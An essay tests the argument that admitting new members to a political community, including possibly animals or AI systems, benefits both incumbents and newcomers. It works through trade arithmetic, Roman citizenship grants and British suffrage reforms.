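# Whether humans and non-humans both gain from sharing one political community

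## The argument for a larger community and how to test it

A political community is a group whose members live under common laws and, in a democracy, share in making them. Few communities have given full membership to everyone they govern. Laws have given conquered peoples, labourers without property, women and enslaved people a lesser standing or none, though states later admitted many of them. More recently, some writers have proposed extending membership to domesticated animals, AI systems and digital minds (possible minds that run on computers and have experiences or interests of their own).

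Inclusion means giving a group a legal or political standing in a community that it lacked before. Incumbents are those who already have full standing, and newcomers are those whom the community admits. Sapient beings are those that can reason, plan and understand others, whatever they are made of. According to one argument for inclusion, admitting new sapient beings to a community produces a mutual benefit, meaning that incumbents and newcomers both do better than they would have done without inclusion. The argument is attractive because it requires no sacrifice from anyone, but for the same reason it fails wherever one side loses, even if there are other good reasons for inclusion.

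### The premises

In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Newcomers bring labour, knowledge and trade that the incumbents could otherwise get only at a higher cost, or not at all.
2. Exclusion costs the incumbents something: they pay to police the excluded group, they risk revolt, and they waste the talent of those whom they bar from the work they would do best.
3. Newcomers gain from a secure standing, because it lets them keep what they make and choose what to do.
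4. These gains and savings outweigh whatever the incumbents give up by sharing their position.
5. Therefore inclusion pays both sides.

Few people dispute that newcomers gain. The difficult claim is that incumbents gain more than they give up. It is easy to leave this claim unstated, because a list of the good things newcomers bring can look like a complete argument.

In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguishes production and exchange, which increase total wealth, from predation and conflict, which only redistribute it, minus whatever the struggle uses up. A community that holds down an excluded group loses labour because it pays guards who could have grown food, and because members of the group put effort into resisting or escaping instead of working. It also wastes talent, and this loss is the difference between what people would have produced in the work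 that suits them and what they produce in the work left open to them. The stronger side may still gain more from predation than from peace. Hirshleifer treats it as an open question whether closer economic ties make a peaceful settlement more likely.

This argument is often made alongside a different claim, that incumbents owe newcomers a place whether or not anyone gains. The philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Political Animals* that humans must recognise domesticated animals as co-citizens because humans bred them into human society and closed off their other ways of living. They also expect some benefit to people, since a form of citizenship with room for animals might serve children and people with disabilities better. But they base the duty on the history of domination, so it would stand even if human households ended up poorer. Evidence about whether incumbents gain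 or lose therefore can neither establish nor refute the moral claim. The two claims merge only under the view called justice as mutual advantage, which holds that rules of justice bind only those who gain from keeping them with one another. Philosophers often discuss this view through David Hume's thought experiment about a powerless rational species.

### Three grades of inclusion

"Inclusion" can mean three very different things, and much confusion comes from switching between them. The lowest grade is protection, a right not to be harmed in certain ways, and laws against cruelty give animals some of it. The middle grade is the private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injury. A foreign resident without a vote may have all of these. The highest grade is political membership, a share in making the community's decisions, usually by vote or representation. In *On Democracy*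 (1998), the political scientist Robert Dahl writes that membership in a modern democracy includes the rights to vote, run for office, speak freely, form independent political organisations and have independent sources of information.

Beings can also influence decisions without voting. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, mention a right to speak before a council, representation by a trade union, and laws that make officials review how their decisions affect particular interests. Such laws require nothing of the beings whose interests are reviewed, so they suit beings that could never vote.

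Gains from one grade of membership do not prove that the next would bring gains too. Members of a group that has only protection own nothing they could sell, and no court will enforce a buyer's promise to them. If protecting them saves the incumbents the cost of guards, that saving is little evidence of how much either side would gain from contracts. The step from contracts to votes is larger still. A contract needs the consent of both parties, so each party to a well-informed bargain can be expected to gain by its own standards. That reason to expect mutual gain is missing from elections, where a majority binds the minority that voted against it.

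Admitting new voters also directly reduces the voting power of existing ones. The political philosopher Robert Goodin observes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that if a vote is useful to those who have it, they have an obvious reason to resist giving it to others, since every new vote dilutes the old ones. A hundred existing voters who admit fifty newcomers keep two-thirds of the votes. If they admit a hundred and fifty, they keep 40 per cent and can be outvoted every time. This is a strict conflict of interests, because shares of voting power always add up to 100 per cent and one group can gain only if the other loses. But the laws that the enlarged electorate passes may make everyone richer, or they may transfer wealth from one group to the other, and only evidence about the laws can settle which.

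Goodin also makes a positive case for common rules. People who deal with one another often, deeply and over a wide range of matters could negotiate each dispute or opportunity as it arises, but standing rules that apply automatically are more efficient. He compares this with a firm that hires workers on long contracts instead of finding day labourers every morning. He acknowledges that this reasoning shows only who should live under the same authority. To conclude that they should also have a vote, he needs the further premise that people should have a democratic say in the rules that govern them, which the efficiency argument does not establish.

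### Who has a claim to a say

That further premise has its own literature. *Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989) devotes a chapter to "The Problem of Inclusion", which is how to decide who belongs to a self-governing body of citizens. Two principles dominate the answers.

According to the all-subjected principle, everyone subject to the laws should have a say in making them. In *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, Andrić (2020) states the principle as a condition that is both necessary and sufficient: people have a right to take part in a decision if and only if they are subject to it. In *On Democracy*, Dahl applied the idea to existing states, arguing that a country may not deny political rights to any adult who lives there permanently and is subject to its laws.

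The all-affected principle goes further and gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. It descends from a maxim in the Codex of Justinian that what touches all must be approved by all. Dahl stated a modern version in 1970 and thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. Fung and Gray recount that he also saw difficulties at once. Residents of one city might need a vote on schools but not on zoning. Heavy taxpayers might claim extra votes because tax decisions affect them more. And a friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in United States elections. Goodin accepted something close to that last consequence in a 2007 article, arguing that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

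The all-subjected principle covers more people than it seems to. Goodin points out that states claim the right to punish foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism against them, so many people are subject to laws made in countries they have never visited. In *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), he and Gustaf Arrhenius argue that the principle works best as a part of its rival. They treat those subject to the law as a subset of those it affects.

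Laura Valentini doubts that either principle can hold generally. Following Robert Nozick, she notes that refusing a marriage proposal may deeply affect the suitor, but he gets no vote on the decision. The owner of a flat does not need to consult an intruder before the police keep him out, and a teacher does not need her pupils' votes before she sets an exam. Defenders of the all-affected principle reply that it applies only within the limits of individual rights. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, answers that even this narrower version merely coincides with the right result in some cases, and that other considerations explain the result: equality, stability, security, respect for fundamental rights, and what is feasible in the circumstances.

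If she is right, evidence about gains and losses is relevant to who should vote, because peace and security are among the values she would use to judge an electorate. That evidence matters less under the two standard principles, since a group may be subject to the laws, and so have a strong claim to vote, even if admitting it makes existing members worse off.

Both principles also assume an answer about which beings count, since Andrić's refers to persons and Dahl's to adults. Valentini distinguishes two senses of subjection: being coerced by threat of sanctions and being addressed by commands that claim authority. A warden who locks up a dog under a leash law uses force on it, but it is doubtful that the law threatens or commands the dog. A machine that can read the law and act on it might fit both senses much better, if it counts as a person.

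### Gains from trade, with numbers

The economic side of the argument depends on comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo set out in 1817. A group has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than another group would. Even a group that is worse at making everything can have one. For example, if newcomers are better than incumbents at producing both food and tools, the incumbents can still have a comparative advantage in one of the two.

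| | Food in an hour | Tools in an hour | Food given up for one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Newcomer | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Newcomers can gain from trading with incumbents even though they produce more of both goods per hour. An incumbent gives up 2 units of food to make a tool and a newcomer gives up only 1, so both gain at any exchange rate between those figures. Suppose one tool trades for 1.5 units of food. An incumbent who spends an hour farming can trade the 2 units of food for 1.33 tools, whereas an hour of toolmaking would have produced 1. A newcomer who spends an hour making tools can trade the 6 tools for 9 units of food, whereas an hour of farming would have produced 6.

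The incumbents trade the 9 units of food they grow in four and a half hours for the newcomer's 6 tools. Working alone for the same time, the incumbents would have made 4.5 tools and the newcomer would have produced 6 units of food. Specialisation therefore adds 1.5 tools and 3 units of food, without anyone working longer or more skilfully. Boudreaux, in *Comparative Advantage*, gets the same kind of result on an imaginary island, where Ann outproduces Bob in both fish and bananas, yet the pair still end up with 25 more fish a month between them.

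The price's position within the range determines who gets most of the gain. At 1.2 food per tool, an incumbent can trade an hour's farming output for 1.67 tools, two-thirds more than they could make in that hour. A newcomer can trade an hour's tool output for 7.2 food, a fifth more than they could grow. So the side that is worse at everything can gain more than the other, as Econlib's teaching page *Comparative Advantage* also points out. The theory does not imply that the gain will be large or, where the newcomers are machines, that a human worker's earnings will cover the cost of living.

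### Seizure and broken bargains

This arithmetic assumes that neither side can seize what the other has. Suppose the incumbents could instead force a newcomer to make tools and take all six, ignoring the prisoner's upkeep. If this took four guards, each guard's hour would bring in 1.5 tools, more than the 1.33 from trade. If it took five, an hour would bring in only 1.2, and the incumbents would do better by trading. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much the stronger side would lose to policing and revolt. If it would lose little, comparative advantage gives it no reason to stop using force. The stronger side may also be the newcomers, who are far more productive in this example.

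Even when both sides would prefer a peaceful bargain, a commitment problem may prevent one. It is hard to make a bargain that one side will later have the power and the motive to break. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back without risk, but prefers peace to an open gunfight. Both would be better off agreeing to leave each other alone, but with no sheriff to enforce the agreement, neither can believe the other's promise. Repeated dealings do not solve the problem, because whoever is shot dead cannot retaliate later.

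Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that change the parties' future bargaining power. Inclusion often changes that power. Incumbents who grant the vote cannot be sure how a larger electorate will use it, and newcomers who accept property rights without the vote cannot be sure that the incumbents won't repeal them. Newcomers may therefore need some political power before they can rely on a bargain over contracts, although gains from contracts do not by themselves show that extending the vote is beneficial. Courts and constitutions can enforce such bargains, but only as long as whoever controls the community leaves them alone.

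### The tests of mutual benefit

A claim of mutual benefit means little without a baseline, the situation to which the outcome is compared. Economists usually measure gains from trade against no trade at all. The incumbents in the example gain by that measure, but they lose if the alternative is that four guards can hold a newcomer captive, because property rights for newcomers cut the incumbents' takings from 1.5 tools an hour to 1.33. Almost any legal standing is better for the newcomers than captivity, but far fewer kinds are better than independence. Since mutual benefit means doing better than without inclusion, the relevant baseline is what would really have happened without it, which historically has often been domination.

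Some members of a group can also lose even when the group gains on average. Suppose the incumbents traded among themselves at 2 units of food per tool before the newcomers arrived. An incumbent who can only make tools earned 2 units of food an hour then and earns 1.5 now, a loss of a quarter, while every incumbent farmer can buy a third more tools with the same food. Some newcomers lose too, because a tool used to cost 1 unit of food among them. A newcomer who can only farm now gets 4 tools for an hour's work instead of 6. It is much harder for inclusion to benefit every member of a group than to benefit the group as a whole.

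Compensation can close that gap. If the incumbents have three farmers for every toolmaker, each farmer can give up a sixth of a unit of food an hour to restore the toolmaker's old income. The farmer's remaining food still buys 1.22 tools, more than before the newcomers came. But the toolmaker is no better off if the farmers could make this payment and don't. In any actual case, one has to ask who lost, whether anyone compensated them, and who paid for it. The answers may be uncomfortable if the losers had been living off the coercion of others, because restoring their income doesn't mean they were owed it.

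The hardest part of testing the argument is estimating what would have happened without the admission. If wages in a community rise by 10 per cent in the decade after it admits a group, the rise may have little to do with the admission. Wages might have risen by 8 per cent over the same years in a similar community that admitted nobody. Inclusion could then account for about two percentage points, and only if the two communities were otherwise alike. Growth may also lead to admission, because a community that is already getting richer may need more workers.

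## Rome: citizenship for conquered peoples

Historians often credit Rome's success as an empire partly to its generosity with citizenship (Lavan 2016, *The Spread of Roman Citizenship, 14-212 CE*). Over several centuries, Rome granted citizenship to immigrants, former slaves, some defeated communities, the free population of Italy and finally almost every free person in the empire.

A Roman citizen could own property and sue under Roman law, appeal against a death sentence and, under the Republic, vote in assemblies at Rome. Rome did not always grant these rights together. Coskun (2009), in *Civitas Romana*, finds that as the city expanded in the centuries before 241 BC, new citizens usually received equal rights in civil law but only qualified rights to take part in politics.

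### The Social War

By the second century BC many of the peoples of Italy were Rome's allies, who supplied soldiers for its wars but had no vote in its assemblies. The main surviving account of their revolt, the Social War (from *socii*, "allies"), is in *Civil Wars*, which the Greek historian Appian wrote more than two centuries later. According to Appian, the consul Fulvius Flaccus proposed in 125 BC that the allies become partners in the empire instead of subjects, and the Senate sent him away to command a war. In 91 BC the tribune Livius Drusus promised them citizenship, and an assassin stabbed him at home. The knights, a wealthy order below the senators, then forced through a law to prosecute anyone who had helped the Italians towards citizenship. The allies formed a league, and their envoys complained in Rome that they had helped to build the empire but could not become its citizens.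 The Senate refused to hear them unless they first repented.

Each side fielded about 100,000 men. Rome was so short of soldiers that it enrolled freed slaves in the army for the first time, to guard the coast. Appian's figures for the dead are rough at best, but they include 15,000 Italians at one river crossing and about 20,000 outside the town of Nola.

During the war the Senate voted citizenship to the allies who had stayed loyal. The Etruscans accepted gladly, and Appian thought the offer made wavering allies more loyal and gave the rebels hope of similar terms. By the end of the war nearly all of Italy had become part of the Roman state. The nineteenth-century historian Mommsen, in *The Revolt of the Italian Subjects, and the Sulpician Revolution*, remarked that the Italians had won by force what Rome had long refused when they asked for it. The threat of revolt is also part of the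 later history of votes for working men.

The old citizens still protected their voting power. Roman citizens voted in thirty-five districts called tribes, each with one vote. Appian reports that the Romans put the new citizens into ten extra tribes that voted last, so that they could not outvote the old citizens. A majority was twenty-three of the forty-five tribes, so if twenty-three of the old tribes agreed, the vote was decided before any new citizen voted. The new citizens had 22 per cent of the tribal votes, although Appian says they far outnumbered the old citizens.

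In 88 BC the tribune Publius Sulpicius proposed to spread the new citizens across all the tribes. Old and new citizens fought with sticks and stones, Sulpicius's supporters killed a consul's son, and he got his law passed. The quarrel was also about command of a profitable war in Asia, because the general Marius hoped to use the Italians' votes to get the command. Appian traces the later civil wars between Roman armies to this dispute. Rome had only postponed the conflict over voting power when it admitted people whose votes hardly counted.

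Whether both sides gained from the grant depends on the alternative. Citizenship was better for both than more years of war. But if Rome had granted it in 91 BC, both could probably have had much the same result without the deaths. Rome also got fewer soldiers than it expected. Licinianus, an ancient writer whom Mommsen quotes, records that the rebels who had surrendered received citizenship, promised many thousands of men and sent barely fifteen cohorts (units of roughly five hundred men).

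What the allies gained is harder to judge, because they may not have wanted citizenship. TheCollector's *The Social War (91-87 BCE)* explains that modern historians disagree about whether they fought to join Rome or to be free of it. The encyclopedia article *Social War (91–87 BC)* includes the argument that Appian, who lived when people prized citizenship, wrongly assumed that Italians had always wanted it. A Roman could not yet hold a second citizenship, so accepting the offer meant giving up local autonomy. Mommsen thought it natural for Naples to hesitate, because its treaty exempted its people from service on land and guaranteed their Greek constitution. Any allies who fought for independence got citizenship only because they failed to break away from Rome.

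### Claudius and the Gallic notables

In AD 48 leading men from Gallia Comata, the part of Gaul that Julius Caesar had conquered a century earlier, asked for the right to hold office at Rome, which could lead to a seat in the Senate. They were already Roman citizens. The emperor Claudius, who was revising the list of senators, supported them in a speech. The historian Tacitus rewrote the speech for his *Annals* sixty or seventy years later and put the opponents' arguments before it. A broken bronze tablet found at Lyon in 1528 preserves much of the original.

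In *Admitting Provincials to the Senate, 48 CE*, an extract from Tacitus, opponents of admitting Gauls argued that Italy was not too feeble to supply its own capital with senators. Native-born citizens had once been enough, they said, and Romans still cited the courage of those days as an example. The Veneti and Insubres of northern Italy had already burst into the Senate, and now a mob of foreigners would follow. Rich Gauls would fill every place, leaving no distinctions for the remaining old nobility or for a poor senator from Latium, the district around Rome. The Gauls' grandfathers and great-grandfathers had destroyed Roman armies and besieged Caesar at Alesia, and in an earlier war Gauls had killed Romans at the city's altars. The opponents concluded that the Gauls could keep the title of citizens but should not degrade the Senate and its offices.

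Claudius answers in Tacitus that his own earliest Roman ancestor was an immigrant and that great families had come from all over Italy. He says Rome had peace at home and success abroad when it gave citizenship to the people beyond the Po and replenished an exhausted empire with the most vigorous provincials. He argues that Sparta and Athens fell despite their military strength because they treated conquered peoples as aliens, whereas Romulus made several nations fellow citizens on the same day he fought them. Like the Gauls, the Etruscans and Samnites had humiliated Rome, and the war with the Gauls had been the shortest of all. Since Gauls now shared Roman manners and married into Roman families, Claudius wants them to bring their gold to Rome instead of keeping it to themselves. He adds that all customs now considered ancient were once new.

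This reply hardly addresses the complaint about Senate seats. Seats were scarce, and any seat given to a Gaul was one an Italian family could not have. Claudius argues that the empire as a whole would gain, which may be true even if the senators he was addressing lost.

Claudius is more defensive in *Speech to the Senate*, a translation of the bronze text. He begs the senators not to recoil from his proposal because it is new, then recounts Rome's foreign kings and many changes of constitution. He reminds them that Augustus and Tiberius had wanted good and wealthy men from the colonies and towns in the Senate. He raises the objection that an Italian senator is preferable to a provincial. Griffin (1982), in *The Lyons Tablet and Tacitean Hindsight*, reads his answer as a promise to protect Italian priority while leaving room for deserving provincials. Vienne and Lyon had already sent senators.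 He weighs the Gauls' hundred years of loyalty against their ten years of war with Caesar.

Athens, Sparta and the appeal for Gallic gold are missing from the surviving bronze text of Claudius's speech. He may have mentioned them in lines that are now lost, and Griffin finds a hint of the appeal for gold in Claudius's praise of wealthy senators. But Marie Roux's commentary *Tacitus, Annals XI.23-24* suggests that this appeal reflects Tacitus's own time, when admitting provincials was much less controversial. The general theory that openness made Rome great may therefore owe more to Tacitus than to Claudius.

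The objections survive only in Tacitus's version and are even less reliable as evidence. Griffin notes that most scholars think he worked them out from Claudius's answers. She also finds it plausible that he deliberately made the opponents' case absurd, since a plea for the old nobility and families from Latium alone seems unlikely in the 40s AD.

Claudius also left out the revolts in Gaul in AD 21. Roux notes in *Lyon Tablet (CIL XIII, 1668)* that the Aedui, a Gallic people, had been deeply involved in them. The Senate nevertheless admitted the Aedui first because of their old alliance with Rome, and leading men of other Gallic cities had followed by the end of Claudius's reign. These men plainly valued admission. The Dutch article *De bronzen inscriptie van keizer Claudius' rede in het heiligdom* argues that Gallic nobles put up the bronze inscription, at a politically important sanctuary,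 because it served their interests.

### The edict of AD 212

In 212 or early 213 the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to all or almost all the free inhabitants of the empire. The senator Cassius Dio, one of the few contemporaries to mention the grant, wrote that Caracalla claimed to be honouring his subjects but really wanted revenue, because non-citizens were exempt from certain taxes (quoted in WordDisk's *Edict of Caracalla*). Rocco (2010), in *The Reasons Behind Constitutio Antoniniana and Its Effects on the Roman Military*, agrees that Caracalla wanted money, chiefly for the army, and argues that he also wanted more recruits for the legions, which enlisted citizens. Most of the new citizens gained standing in Roman law but little share in government, because citizenship by then carried little political power. Griffin notes that under the emperors, citizens from outside the senatorial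 families needed the emperor's permission to stand for office.

A ruler can profit from a measure that also helps his subjects, so a tax motive does not rule out mutual benefit. But it means provincials paid for their new status. No surviving source shows whether an ordinary farmer gained more from Roman law than he lost in tax.

The size of the change depends on how many people were already citizens. Lavan tested the older view that citizenship had spread so far by 212 that Caracalla only completed the process. He modelled the main ways in which provincials became citizens, which were army service, office in certain privileged towns, grants to individuals or communities, and, for slaves, being freed by a citizen master. He set the highest and lowest plausible values for about forty quantities, such as the size of the army and the rate at which owners freed slaves. With every quantity at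 its extreme, the share of free provincials who were citizens in 212 could have been as low as 7 per cent or as high as 85. When he ran the model 50,000 times with values chosen at random between the limits, the share fell between 15 and 33 per cent in 95 per cent of the runs. In AD 14 it had been around 4 to 7 per cent.

He acknowledges that the result depends on his own judgement of the limits. He deliberately erred towards overestimating the number of citizens, so the upper figure is firmer than the lower. His single best estimates, which he considers too uncertain to rely on, are 51 million people in the provinces, 13 per cent of them slaves, and 10 million citizens. On those numbers, about 34 million people became citizens at once. Lavan (2021), in *Quantifying the spread of Roman citizenship in the province of Asia*, suggests that citizenship had not been spreading steadily in that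 province. The share of citizens in many of its cities may have stopped growing or even fallen during the second century, partly because Roman law disadvantaged marriages between citizens and non-citizens.

These figures are evidence against the premise that excluding people from citizenship does serious harm to the state. Rome held its provinces for two centuries while at least two-thirds of their free inhabitants had no citizenship. Citizenship did not guarantee loyalty either, since citizens led many of the provincial revolts of the first century.

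### Whether citizenship lost its worth

Claudius's opponents feared for the dignity of the Senate, and some modern historians think that citizenship lost value as it spread. A. N. Sherwin-White, whose study of Roman citizenship was long the standard account, held that much of that value was gone before 212. Part of the evidence comes from criminal law. Second-century jurists began to write of *honestiores*, a vaguely defined upper rank that probably took in senators, knights, town councillors and veterans with their families. The law exempted them from the harshest penalties, which still applied to the *humiliores*, the lower rank. On this view, citizenship had become too common to protect anyone, so the law began to protect a smaller group instead.

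Lavan disputes this for the period before the edict, when citizens were still a minority in the provinces. These citizens were safe from summary violence by officials and could appeal against a capital sentence, but once convicted they had always faced the full penalty. The *honestiores* therefore gained a new privilege without taking an old one from other citizens. The surviving law books contain much more about rank than about citizenship, but their compilers worked in the fifth and sixth centuries, when nearly every free person was a citizen, and had little reason to copy old rules about non-citizens.

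His reply is convincing for the years up to 212, but it doesn't answer the objection for the years after. The right to appeal is useful however many people have it, but existing citizens lost the advantage of ranking above their neighbours in 212, when those neighbours gained the same status. Most of the new citizens were presumably *humiliores*, since the propertied elite who ran the towns made up only 1 or 2 per cent of the free population. They became citizens under a legal system that already punished people according to rank. Many still took the emperor's family name, Aurelius, and used it on inscriptions. If they did so by choice, as Lavan thinks likely, they saw some value in their new status.

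### Who gained, and what nobody can measure

Local elites benefited because holding office in a privileged town could bring citizenship to a man and his relatives. Non-citizen soldiers also normally received citizenship after twenty-five years' service, and *The army and the spread of Roman citizenship* estimates that 0.9 to 1.6 million soldiers and children became citizens this way between AD 14 and 212. Lavan's model assumes that only 35 to 55 per cent of recruits survived that long, so Rome had the service of many men it never had to reward with citizenship. In AD 140 Rome stopped extending the grant to the existing children of most of these soldiers. As non-citizens, the soldiers could not vote against the change, and Rome was not bound to keep the old terms.

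Caracalla's edict was Rome's widest extension of citizenship, but it did nothing for slaves, who Lavan estimates were 6 to 20 per cent of the provincial population. Rome was unusual in making citizens of many freed slaves, but the children they already had remained in slavery. Owners profited from slavery, so they had a motive to free women only after the women had borne most of their children, and the evidence suggests that owners did this.

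No one can say how much better or worse off most people became. Ancient writers left no series of incomes or lifespans from before and after a grant, and inscriptions mostly record families who could afford them. The edict covered every province at once, which left no similar province for comparison. A plague between 165 and 189 had reduced the provincial population by between 1 and 30 per cent, and decades of political crisis followed the edict. Lavan suggests that the edict may have strengthened loyalty and helped the empire survive those crises, but historians cannot separate its effect from everything else that was happening. Tacitus's comparison with Sparta and Athens has the same weakness, because those cities differed from Rome in size, institutions and enemies as well as in whom they admitted.

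## Britain and the United States: votes for working men, rights for women

At the start of the nineteenth century, a small minority of British men elected the House of Commons. Some members represented boroughs with as few as 100 voters, while Manchester had no member. Parliament extended the vote five times between 1832 and 1928, without the new voters having to fight a war first, as Rome's Italian allies had. Each time, politicians agreed to dilute the power of the voters who had elected them.

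### The five Reform Acts

The Act of 1832 gave the vote to borough householders whose property was worth at least ten pounds a year, and it moved seats from decayed boroughs to the counties and the growing industrial cities. In 1867 Parliament gave the vote to many urban working men by lowering the property threshold, and in 1884 it extended household suffrage to the countryside. The Act of 1918 dropped the property test for men and gave the vote to most women over thirty. In 1928 women got the vote at twenty-one, on the same terms as men.

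| | Main newcomers | Share of adult men with the vote | Share of all adults with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1832 | | 12% | 6% |
| After 1832 | Middle-class householders | 17% | 9% |
| After 1867 | Urban working men | 33% | 17% |
| After 1884 | Rural working men | 55% | 28% |
| After 1918 | Remaining men, most women over thirty | Nearly all | About three-quarters |
| After 1928 | Remaining women | Nearly all | Nearly all |

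The figures are rounded estimates, and those for all adults up to 1884 are half the figures for men. *Democratizing from Within*, by Basu, Boix and colleagues, gives a much lower starting point, under 5 per cent of adult men. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate cited in Aidt and Franck's *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that about 344,000 people voted in England in 1831. England had 14 million inhabitants, so if a quarter of them were adult men, about a tenth of adult men voted.

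### A promise nobody would believe

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich elite gave poorer people the vote because it feared revolution and could not prevent one by conceding less. The elite's choice needs explaining because new voters who are poorer than the old ones will probably vote to tax the rich.

In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. The poor cannot organise a revolt in most years, but a slump or a lost war occasionally makes one possible. The rich can respond by taxing themselves and giving the money to the poor, but everyone knows they will stop once the danger has passed. Extending the vote solves this commitment problem because the poor majority can then keep setting taxes in years when there is no threat of revolt.

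An invented example shows when the vote is necessary. Suppose four-fifths of the people are poor and earn 50 a year, and the rest are rich and earn 300. The state can tax incomes at up to 20 per cent, above which people move their work out of its reach, and it shares the proceeds equally. A revolution would give everything to the poor but destroy 56 per cent of it.

| | Poor person's yearly income | Rich person's yearly income |
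|---|---|---|
| Elite rule without transfers | 50 | 300 |
| Revolution | 55 | 0 |
| Democracy | 60 | 260 |

The rich could instead keep power and pay the full transfer only in dangerous years. A poor person would then have 60 in those years and 50 in the others. Let *q* be the chance that any future year is dangerous, and suppose people value next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's. In a dangerous year, this arrangement is worth as much to a poor person as a steady income of 60 − 9(1 − *q*). If *q* is 0.2, that comes to 52.8, which is less than the 55 a revolution is worth, so the poor revolt unless they get the vote. If *q* is 0.6, the arrangement is worth 56.4, and the rich can keep the vote to themselves, as they can whenever *q* is above 4/9.

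So a better organised working class may be less likely to get the vote, because it threatens the elite often enough to make the elite's promises of money believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a real democracy. Nearly all German men over twenty-five could vote after 1870, but their parliament could not appoint ministers.

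In this model, whether the elite gains from reform depends on what would have happened without it. Each rich person loses 40 a year compared with undisturbed rule and gains 260 compared with revolution. If a revolution would otherwise have happened, the elite gains from reform, and both sides can benefit because reform avoids the destruction a revolution would have caused. If the threat was a bluff, reform was only a transfer from rich to poor.

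People at the time talked about revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform bill, told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Machine-breaking, mass meetings and rural riots had by then disturbed the country for twenty years. In the 1850s Lord John Russell proposed votes for better-off workers, but the Commons saw no need for them. By 1867, however, there had been a sharp economic downturn and riots in London's Hyde Park.

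Acemoglu and Robinson also find the redistribution that their model predicts. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. The share of ten-year-olds at school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 when one person has everything, rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871 and fell to 0.44 by 1901. But health insurance, unemployment insurance and state pensions came only between 1906 and 1914, so they cannot explain the earlier fall in inequality. Wider schooling and laws that favoured workers may explain part of that fall, as may the growing proportion of skilled workers.

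The model fits 1832 worse than 1867. In the basic model, a partial extension of the vote works as a commitment only if it gives the poor a majority. The Act of 1832 left more than four-fifths of men without a vote, including the labourers who had rioted. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest adding a middle class to the model to explain gradual reform, but the poorest rioters would still have received nothing they could rely on. The model also assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions in 1850 took it from 2.8 million of them.

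### Riots and votes for reform

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began the Swing riots, which spread across much of rural England by the following spring. The riots peaked just after a general election. Another election followed from April to June 1831, after the first reform bill passed a Commons vote by 302 to 301. The Whigs and the more radical members supported reform and most Tories opposed it, so the second election was close to a referendum on the bill.

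Aidt and Franck used this timing to test whether fear of revolt changed votes. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They then compared each constituency's count with the share of its seats that reformers won in 1831, allowing for the share they had won in 1830. Constituencies with more riots nearby moved further towards reform. On the most cautious estimates, the riots account for about half of the reformers' gain between the two elections.

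Riots might have been more common in places already turning towards reform. The riots spread along roads, so Aidt and Franck used travel time from Sevenoaks, where the first riots broke out, to isolate differences in rioting that had little to do with local politics. This method and a comparison of similar constituencies gave effects two to five times as large, enough to account for the reformers' whole gain. They also checked the 1830 election, held before most of the riots, and found that the riots did not predict its results.

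This is good evidence that unrest helped to pass the Act, but the riots did not create the demand for reform, since the Whig leaders had wanted votes for respectable property owners long before 1830. The riots helped them get a majority for a bill that did not give the rioters the vote. The evidence is therefore weaker for the other half of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, that the vote was a promise of redistribution to the people threatening the elite.

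Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently from the voters. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied the division of March 1831, which was decided by one vote before the second election. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform were important, and some members backed the bill because their counties stood to gain seats. Violent unrest in towns had some influence on members, but rural unrest had none. Men without votes could thus influence Parliament through petitions and meetings as well as through fear of violence.

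### Sewers instead of favours

*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* divides theories of the franchise into two kinds. In redistributive theories, extending the vote moves income away from the old elite, which agrees only because it fears something worse. In collective-action theories, extending the vote makes it easier to pay for public goods, such as clean water, that benefit everyone in a place. A group that loses from a transfer could still gain from a public good.

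In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), the main collective-action account of nineteenth-century Britain, Lizzeri and Persico argue that many existing voters gained from sharing the vote because it forced politicians to stop buying support with favours. In their simplest example, with round numbers added, 100 people have one pound each and 50 of them can vote. The government can spend all 100 pounds on a public good worth 3 pounds to each person, or tax everyone and give the money to people of its choice.

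1. One party promises the public good. Each voter would get 3 pounds' worth from it.
2. Its rival promises slightly more than 3 pounds in cash to 33 of the voters, and nothing to anyone else.
3. The rival wins by 33 votes to 17. The other 17 voters and the 50 people without votes all lose their pound and get nothing.
4. Now suppose all 100 people can vote. The same money still buys only 33 votes, which is no longer a majority, so the rival has to offer the public good too.
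5. Everyone now gets 3 pounds' worth. The 33 favoured voters are about as well off as before, and the other 67 people are 3 pounds better off.

No one threatened anyone, and the existing voters as a group gained from losing their monopoly on the vote. They did not know in advance who would be among the 33, so all of them had reason to want reform.

The result depends on the government being able to provide a public good. If it can only redistribute money, every existing voter loses when new voters claim a share, and Lizzeri and Persico prove that the elite then unanimously opposes reform. In their fuller model, reform hurts the voters whom politicians most want to win over, because those voters had been getting the favours, but a majority of the elite still gains if public goods are valuable enough.

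Drains were very valuable in industrial cities. In the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29, more than ten years below the national figure. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. The statistician William Farr warned in 1838 that epidemics from London's poor east end spread west and killed people there too. A rich voter who paid for drains in a slum was therefore partly protecting himself.

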